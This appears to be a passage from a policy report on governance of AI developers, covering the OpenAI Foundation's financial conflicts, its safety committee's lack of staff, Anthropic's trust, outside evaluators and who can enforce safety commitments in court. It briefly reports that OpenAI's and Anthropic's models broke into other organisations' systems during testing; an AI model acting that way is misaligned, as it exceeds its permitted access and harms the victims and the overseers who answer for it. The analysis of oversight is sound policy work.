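| OpenAI Foundation, September 2026 | About $190 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None |

In March 2026 the Foundation announced that it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year, so one such delay could cost it more than a year's planned grants. The directors would have less to give to medical research and other causes, though they would lose no money of their own. The mission-only rule on safety questions does not fully remove this pressure, because a director could sincerely argue that a richer Foundation does more for humanity.

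Owning shares can also be a reason for caution, because an accident would hurt the company too. Suppose OpenAI is worth $500 billion and a three-month delay would cost it 1 percent of that, or $5 billion. Suppose also that an accident would cost the company $100 billion and do another $400 billion of damage to everyone else. If *q* is the probability that the delay prevents the accident, the delay is worthwhile for the company when *q* is above 5 percent, because *q* × $100 billion is then more than $5 billion. If the damage to everyone else is included, the delay is worthwhile when *q* is above 1 percent, because the accident would then count as a $500 billion loss.

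If the chance of an accident is between 1 and 5 percent, the Foundation would make more money by allowing the release, but the public would be better off if it waited. The size of the Foundation's stake does not affect these thresholds, because a larger stake increases its losses from a delay and from an accident in the same proportion. But a larger stake means the Foundation gives up more money by waiting when the risk is in this range.

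The Foundation's warrant for an undisclosed number of extra shares may add to the pressure. It requires the share price to rise tenfold, which would take growth of about 17 percent a year for 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant favors speed where the public would benefit from caution and could bias the SSC's decisions about releases.

How much the warrant affects the Foundation's incentives depends on when the share price is tested. Not For Private Gain treats the 15 years as a deadline, in which case an early surge in the price could be enough, and losing the lead to a competitor could be very expensive for the Foundation. OpenAI has described the test as a tenfold rise *after* 15 years. If only the price at the end counts, a few months' delay in 2026 should hardly matter, but a disaster that ruined the company would make the warrant worthless. On either reading,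 a ninefold rise earns the Foundation nothing from the warrant, so the temptation to put the share price first would be greatest if the price were close to the target near the end. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the terms.

The Foundation could become less dependent by selling some of its ordinary shares after a stock market listing and investing the money elsewhere. It would keep its right to appoint directors, which comes from the separate Class N stock. It could also give money away faster. Private foundations generally have to spend about 5 percent of their assets a year, which for the Foundation would be more than $9 billion. Either course would make it easier for other stockholders to remove directors, but the Foundation would also have less to lose when the SSC halts a release.

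### Part-time directors with no known staff

All five members of the SSC are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. When the restructuring closed, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff, according to Fortune (2025). In September 2026, Calvin and his co-authors at Not For Private Gain reported no public evidence that the committee had any staff.

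The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. They included Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who was hired to run a program on making society more resilient to AI, and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced funder of medical research. Its announced hires work on grants and general operations. The Foundation still had no chief executive in September.

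This fits Taylor's description of the nonprofit at the trial as a grantmaking organisation and "not a research organization". A safety body does not have to do its own research, but the SSC does need people who can read a long test report, notice which results are missing and commission a second opinion. Directors with other full-time jobs can do some of this before a major release, but they are unlikely to manage it every week.

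A Support and Services Agreement sets the terms of OpenAI Group's duty to supply the Foundation with staff and resources, but neither organisation has published it. Not For Private Gain rated the company as potentially noncompliant, mainly because it found little sign of support for oversight.

Even generous support would have a drawback if it came as borrowed employees, because their pay and promotion would still depend on the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration has had this problem because it lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, a House committee investigated the arrangement. In its 2020 report, the committee cited an internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the certifying employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent were worried about the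 consequences of reporting it.

The Foundation can easily afford its own specialists. Hiring twenty at $1 million a year each would cost $20 million, or 2 percent of what it planned to spend on grants. If the SSC lacks staff, it is probably because the Foundation's board, most of whose members also run the company, has not made staffing a priority.

Paul Christiano's appointment in September gave the committee a second member with deep technical knowledge. In his statement, Christiano wrote that he hoped to provide "expertise and assistance in a critical moment". The OpenAI Foundation did not mention any staff for the committee when it announced his appointment, and *OpenAI Report Card* still raised doubts about the committee's resources in October. Christiano can help the committee ask much better questions, but he may not be able to check all the answers it receives.

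### Who pays for Anthropic's trust?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) avoids the Foundation's financial conflict because its Class T share has no economic rights, but this also means the share can't fund the trust's work. The trustees are paid for their time, and they may need lawyers or technical advisers, especially in a dispute with the company. Anthropic did not say who would pay for this when it introduced the trust or when it later announced new trustees. Anthropic is the most likely source, since the trust has no known income, but the company can refuse requests it considers clearly unreasonable.

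A company can pay its overseers without controlling them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is funded by fees from the firms it regulates, but it sets the fees itself and the firms have to pay. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would be in a similar position if the company had to provide a fixed annual budget that it could not cut during a disagreement. If the trustees have to ask for money each time they need it, they may hesitate to request it for an investigation that the managers would dislike.

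In November 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that a crisis like OpenAI's could not happen at Anthropic, TIME reported. He was right that the structure is different, since the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive and most of OpenAI's old board had no investors to answer to. But if directors chosen by the trust ever voted to dismiss Dario Amodei, his co-founders and staff could threaten to leave with him, and no class of stock could make them stay. Anthropic also relies on Amazon and Google, both large investors, for much of its computing power.

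### Developers on the boards of safety bodies

Dependence can also begin when developers pay for an outside safety body and help run it. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to study the effects of AI and recommend good practices. The companies provided its initial funding and shared the board equally with people from outside the industry, including representatives of the American Civil Liberties Union and the MacArthur Foundation.

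Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society groups systematically, and that such groups had a shrinking role. Access Now had also come to favor an outright ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that permit mass surveillance. Amazon and Microsoft sold facial recognition software.

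The companies held half the seats on the Partnership on AI's board, but they had more influence than the other side. They could block any proposal by voting together, and they could also withdraw their funding. The Partnership did sometimes criticise the use of AI. In 2019 it warned that American courts were not ready to use algorithms to decide whom to jail before trial, but its founders had little business in that area. Such a body would find it much harder to recommend banning something its founders sell.

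Resigning was Access Now's strongest option, because its name gave the Partnership credibility. But the Partnership had about 100 other members, so it could carry on without Access Now. Several groups leaving together would have been harder to ignore, just as OpenAI's staff had more power as a group than any one employee had alone.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is more openly an industry body. Its member companies fund it and fill its board. It can help competitors share information about dangers and agree on testing methods, but it is unlikely to discipline them.

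The four outside evaluators now working inside OpenAI depend on it for access, although its representatives do not run them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will help find faults in models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is partly a consultant.

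Refusing a developer's money only partly reduces an evaluator's dependence on it. METR has said that it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it could not study an unreleased model if the developer denied it access. The rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and disputes, which should help with the more obvious problems. OpenAI has also agreed to independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, so it would struggle to do without evaluators altogether, but it can still choose which ones to invite back.

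## Who can enforce the arrangement

If OpenAI decided not to invite METR back, METR could complain in public, but it has no known right to a second visit that it could enforce in court. Ties between boards raise the same problem of standing, which is the right to bring a particular claim before a judge.

| What has gone wrong | Who can go to court |
|---|---|
| The OpenAI Foundation's directors neglect to oversee the company | The attorneys general of California and Delaware, and perhaps a fellow director |
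| OpenAI Group ignores the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | The Foundation, under its contract with the company |
| OpenAI Group's or Anthropic's directors give the public benefit too little weight | Stockholders with a large enough holding |
| Anthropic refuses to seat a director whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elected | The trustees |
| The trustees neglect their own duties | Anthropic and some of its larger, long-standing stockholders |

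The Foundation's right to sue OpenAI Group is of limited use because the Foundation's board would normally have to authorise the lawsuit, and most of its members are also directors of the company. Kolter and Christiano could not start the case themselves unless the SSC's unpublished terms let the committee sue on its own. The attorneys general are not parties to the contract, but they could sue the Foundation's directors for letting the company break it.

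### Attorneys general and charities

The law gives a public official the job of enforcing a charity's promises, because the people the charity serves are usually too numerous to do it themselves. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so if any beneficiary could sue, everyone could. In California, the attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. This covers nonprofits from other states that do business in California, such as the OpenAI Foundation, a Delaware corporation that Delaware's attorney general also oversees.

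The attorneys general have authority over the company through the Foundation. In its 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain explains that they could intervene if the Foundation's directors appointed, or failed to remove, company directors who undermined the mission. They could also intervene if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. They would have to show that someone breached a duty, and a judge is unlikely to find a breach just because the attorney general would have waited longer. A committee that read the test results and made a bad decision would probably not be found in breach, but one that never asked for the results could be.

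Until 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit managed the whole business, so charity law covered nearly everything the company did. Charity law now covers much less. Not For Private Gain argues that oversight could still be closer in practice, because OpenAI has made specific promises and has to report on them regularly.

### What the agreement with California adds

Under its agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI must make members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee available to his office twice a year and senior managers available every quarter. The two sides agreed to settle disputes in the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

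The Foundation must also give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control at the company, a change to the company's mission, a material weakening of its own Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. A notice that omits material facts does not count. During the notice period, the attorney general could hire experts at the Foundation's expense and ask a judge to block the change. He has no veto, so the change could go ahead unless a court blocked it.

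The agreement requires the Foundation to pay for the attorney general's experts only when they review one of these transactions, not after a safety incident, even though he may need them more then.

The agreement sets no fines. Its only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, although the company, OpenAI Group, has to carry out many of the promises. A judge could order the Foundation to use its powers over OpenAI Group, but an order against the company might need another legal basis. A lawyer from OpenAI's operating company signed the agreement for the Foundation.

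The California attorney general agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring on the condition that the company had given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his rights. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and extensive negotiations. If OpenAI misled him during that time, he could try to reopen the deal, but few judges would want to undo a restructuring after investors had put in another $122 billion.

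### Five confirmed promises out of twenty

Outside advocates have tried to check whether OpenAI is doing what it promised. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated twenty commitments in the restructuring agreements.

| Rating | Commitments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | OpenAI still publishes its charter of principles |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | OpenAI's leaders meet the attorney general's office |
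| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Company board committees made up only of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety questions |
| To be determined | 2 | Publishing a yearly report on the mission |

"Presumed compliant" mostly means that the group found no sign of a breach but little evidence of compliance. For example, it could find nothing about how often the meetings take place or what they cover. The public has to rely on the attorney general's office, which has this information.

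Not For Private Gain opposed OpenAI's original plan and still regards the restructuring as a loss for the public, which makes its five favorable ratings somewhat more credible. Its rating on the mission-only rule is less persuasive because it is based on the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, and a serious accident does not show that the directors were thinking about profit.

OpenAI can keep some of the promises by doing very little. It was rated "compliant" on its charter of principles for leaving the document on its website. The charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the charter one of the key concessions. But OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation does not include the commitment, so the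 commitment probably does not bind the company.

OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least annually. It had published none by September 2026, and Not For Private Gain expected the first in late October, a year after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain wants the report to cover how OpenAI told the SSC about safety incidents, what the committee did, how much money and staff the committee receives, and how OpenAI would carry out its promise to stop competing. The agreement requires none of this, so OpenAI could arguably comply with a report that describes useful products and leaves out oversight.

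### California sues over the break-in

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He wants money and a court order to stop the practices.

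Bonta filed the suit in the court that the restructuring agreement names for disputes, but he sued under a state law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. That law applies to any business, so he could have brought much the same case if OpenAI had never had a nonprofit, and he can sue the company without first proving that a Foundation director neglected a duty. The suit may still reveal how the Foundation behaved, because his lawyers can demand internal documents that might show what the SSC knew before July.

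Bonta said the attack was one of 80 known incidents, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. OpenAI replied that it had worked thoroughly and openly to understand and correct its models' behavior, and that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem all the leading AI companies share. Anthropic's models have also broken into other organizations' systems during tests, so OpenAI's objection has some merit, though it is a weak defense.

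Other states can use their consumer laws. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Most of them have little authority over the Foundation as a charity.

California has reasons to be lenient with OpenAI. The first promise in the restructuring agreement is to keep both headquarters in the state. The L.A. Times reports that California's AI industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a large budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued about a year after he allowed the restructuring, but a successor might not, and nobody can force an attorney general to bring a case.

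### When a donor or a director sues

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose. He helped found the nonprofit, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued in federal court, arguing that Sam Altman and others had turned a charity into a business for private gain.

OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing, partly because much of his money had reached the nonprofit through intermediaries. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let him go to trial as a donor, reasoning that a stricter rule would make many charitable gifts harder to enforce. In May 2026, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and she accepted its finding. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors.

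Her ruling on standing may help other donors, though it does not bind other judges. The time limit is a serious obstacle because a charity can drift from its purpose over several years, and a donor may not see the pattern until it is too late to sue over the first steps. Few donors can afford such a case. Musk could, but he owned a competing AI company, which made it easy for OpenAI to question his motives.

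A charity's directors may be better placed to enforce the arrangement. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let a minority of a charity's trustees sue the majority for abandoning its purpose. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the court held that a director who has started such a case does not lose standing by losing the seat. Otherwise the majority could end the lawsuit by removing the director who brought it. If these rules applied to the OpenAI Foundation, Kolter or Christiano could sue the nine dual directors. But the Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so a court might apply Delaware law instead.

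California's attorney general can also grant a private party relator status, which lets it sue on the state's behalf. A group like Not For Private Gain would probably need this status to enforce the Foundation's duties in court. Without it, outsiders need a legal claim of their own. Public Citizen and other nonprofits brought such claims in November 2026, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to make them pause AI development.

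### How many shares it takes to sue

Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law lets only certain stockholders sue over how the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) balance profit against the public benefit. In a private company, the stockholders suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. In a listed company, they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

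Stockholders need to hold 2 percent of OpenAI to bring this lawsuit, a stake worth about $17 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. The Foundation holds far more than that, and it is the only large stockholder whose own purpose is OpenAI's mission. But the Foundation's board, which overlaps with the company's, would again have to authorise the lawsuit.

Anthropic stockholders now need a much smaller holding to sue on the company's behalf. The shares closed at about $97.17 on their first day of trading, which valued the company at roughly $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. At that price, 2 percent of the company would have cost $26 billion, but about 20,600 shares were enough to reach the $2 million threshold. A charity or a group of worried employees could pool that many. They would do best to buy early, because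 stockholders who sue generally must have owned shares when the directors made the decision.

A hedge fund that holds shares in Anthropic and thinks the company has given up too much profit has the same right to sue as a shareholder who thinks it has given up too little. Both would find it hard to win, since Delaware law gives directors of public benefit corporations wide discretion. At OpenAI, a claim that directors had considered revenue when deciding a safety question would be stronger, because the company's charter forbids them to do so. The 2 percent ownership threshold may not apply to such a claim, since it covers suits over how directors balance competing interests.

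### Who can sue Anthropic's trustees?

The trustees are well placed to defend their power to elect directors. If Anthropic refused to seat a director they had chosen, they could ask the Court of Chancery to decide who was validly on the board under section 225 of Delaware's corporation law, and the court usually handles these cases quickly. The OpenAI Foundation could do the same. In a dispute over Anthropic's conditional seventh seat, however, a judge would have to uphold both the trust's right to propose a candidate and the nominating committee's right to refuse one.

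Making the trustees do their own job is harder. Courts have long held that a trust needs someone to enforce it, and the LTBT, as a purpose trust, has no beneficiaries to do so. The attorney general enforces charitable trusts, but the LTBT would have difficulty qualifying as one because its purpose includes helping a company make a profit. Courts traditionally refused to uphold most non-charitable purpose trusts.

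A Delaware statute lets a trust's founding document name who can enforce the trust. Morley and colleagues cite this statute as the basis for the enforcement rights of Anthropic and its stockholders. A Delaware trust institution also serves as an administrative trustee with a few narrow powers, mainly so that Delaware's law and courts apply.

The named enforcers have much more reason to sue bold trustees than timid ones. Suppose the trustees leave a board seat empty for a year to avoid an argument with the founders. The managers would not complain, and few investors would mind. Members of the public who did mind could not sue, and Delaware's attorney general probably has no role unless a court treats the trust as charitable. The other trustees could decline to renew a passive colleague's term, but that would not help if they were all passive. If the trustees instead appointed directors who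 wanted to stop selling a profitable model, many people with standing would look for a breach of the trust agreement.

### What a stock market listing reveals

Investors could not read that agreement until shortly before Anthropic's listing. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the trust opaque and its terms undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed its prospectus with 33 exhibits, including the trust and founder agreements, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Only weeks earlier, loops had asked for the trust agreement.

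As a listed company, Anthropic must generally announce within four business days when a director leaves or joins, so a vacancy like the one Jay Kreps left would now quickly become public. It must also disclose changes to its charter. If the prospectus had misdescribed the trust's powers, investors could sue for their losses and the Securities and Exchange Commission could also act.

An investor lawsuit would be about the share price, and a company can protect itself from one by promising little. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in the prospectus, which also warns that Anthropic "cannot assure" investors it will achieve that purpose. That honest warning makes it harder for anyone to claim later that Anthropic misled them.

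Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told La Nación that the incentive to be open could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's corporate structure, because many people will ask questions and the company will want investors' trust. He is probably right about finances and large accidents, but investors are less likely to ask why the trustees chose one director over another.

### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

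The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's has tested a similar arrangement for much longer. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board with primary responsibility for the company's social mission and for protecting the brand's essential character. Most of the board's directors chose their own successors. Unilever controlled the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive after consulting the board.

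In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. Unilever responded in June 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local licensee, who could keep selling there. The independent board voted five to two to sue Unilever, whose two appointees voted against. The board also said Unilever had stopped paying the directors.

The board asked a federal judge in New York to block the sale while the case continued. He refused about seven weeks later because the board had not shown that it would suffer harm that a court could not later repair. The two sides settled in December 2022, and the sale stood.

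Ben & Jerry's sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement by stopping it from speaking publicly about the war in Gaza. In 2025 it also alleged that Unilever had removed Ben & Jerry's chief executive over the company's activism without the required consultation. Unilever denied breaking the agreement.

The dispute then turned to who could sit on the board. Unilever was spinning off its ice cream business as Magnum, which listed its shares in December 2025. Magnum said that the independent board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, no longer met the criteria to serve, citing an outside review of the separate Ben & Jerry's Foundation. It then introduced a nine-year term limit for directors, which ruled out Mittal and two other members. Mittal and her supporters saw this as an attempt to take over the board. By then the second lawsuit was more than a year old, and no court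 had decided whether Unilever had broken its promises.

Magnum was in a legal dispute with the board when it used term limits to rule out board members. Term limits are a normal part of good governance, and the board may well have needed some correction after 25 years of choosing its own members. But setting them also lets an owner who cannot choose a board's members influence the board by deciding who qualifies.

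Slow courts are an even greater worry for an AI safety body. The board waited seven weeks, longer than many of the gaps between model releases, and the court then refused its request. A body trying to stop a dangerous model would have a better argument about irreparable harm, since nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital's computers. It would still have to persuade a judge within days that the technical evidence was sound.

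The comparison with Ben & Jerry's fits the SSC's contract best, because the SSC also has contractual authority over a company with other owners. Unlike Ben & Jerry's board, which could not dismiss Unilever's directors, the Foundation can dismiss OpenAI Group's. Two attorneys general can also enforce the Foundation's duties, while Ben & Jerry's board had only its contract. However, the only members of that board with divided loyalties were the two whom Unilever had appointed.

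### Duties that don't depend on the board

Governments can also require safety measures directly. An Illinois law signed in July 2026, SB 315, requires large developers of advanced AI to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The requirement will apply to OpenAI and Anthropic regardless of who sits on their boards, and neither the Foundation nor the trust can waive it.

OpenAI can end the pilot that now gives its four outside evaluators access, but it will not be able to lawfully skip an audit, even if the previous one embarrassed it. Auditors may still depend on the companies they examine, particularly if developers choose and pay them, as companies usually do with their financial auditors. An annual audit may also come too late to stop a model that is already on sale.

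California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $50 billion in October 2026, so it takes in that much in less than eleven minutes. Such a fine would hardly influence a decision to release a major model, though the publicity might. The SSC could stop the release with three votes, but no law requires it to vote.
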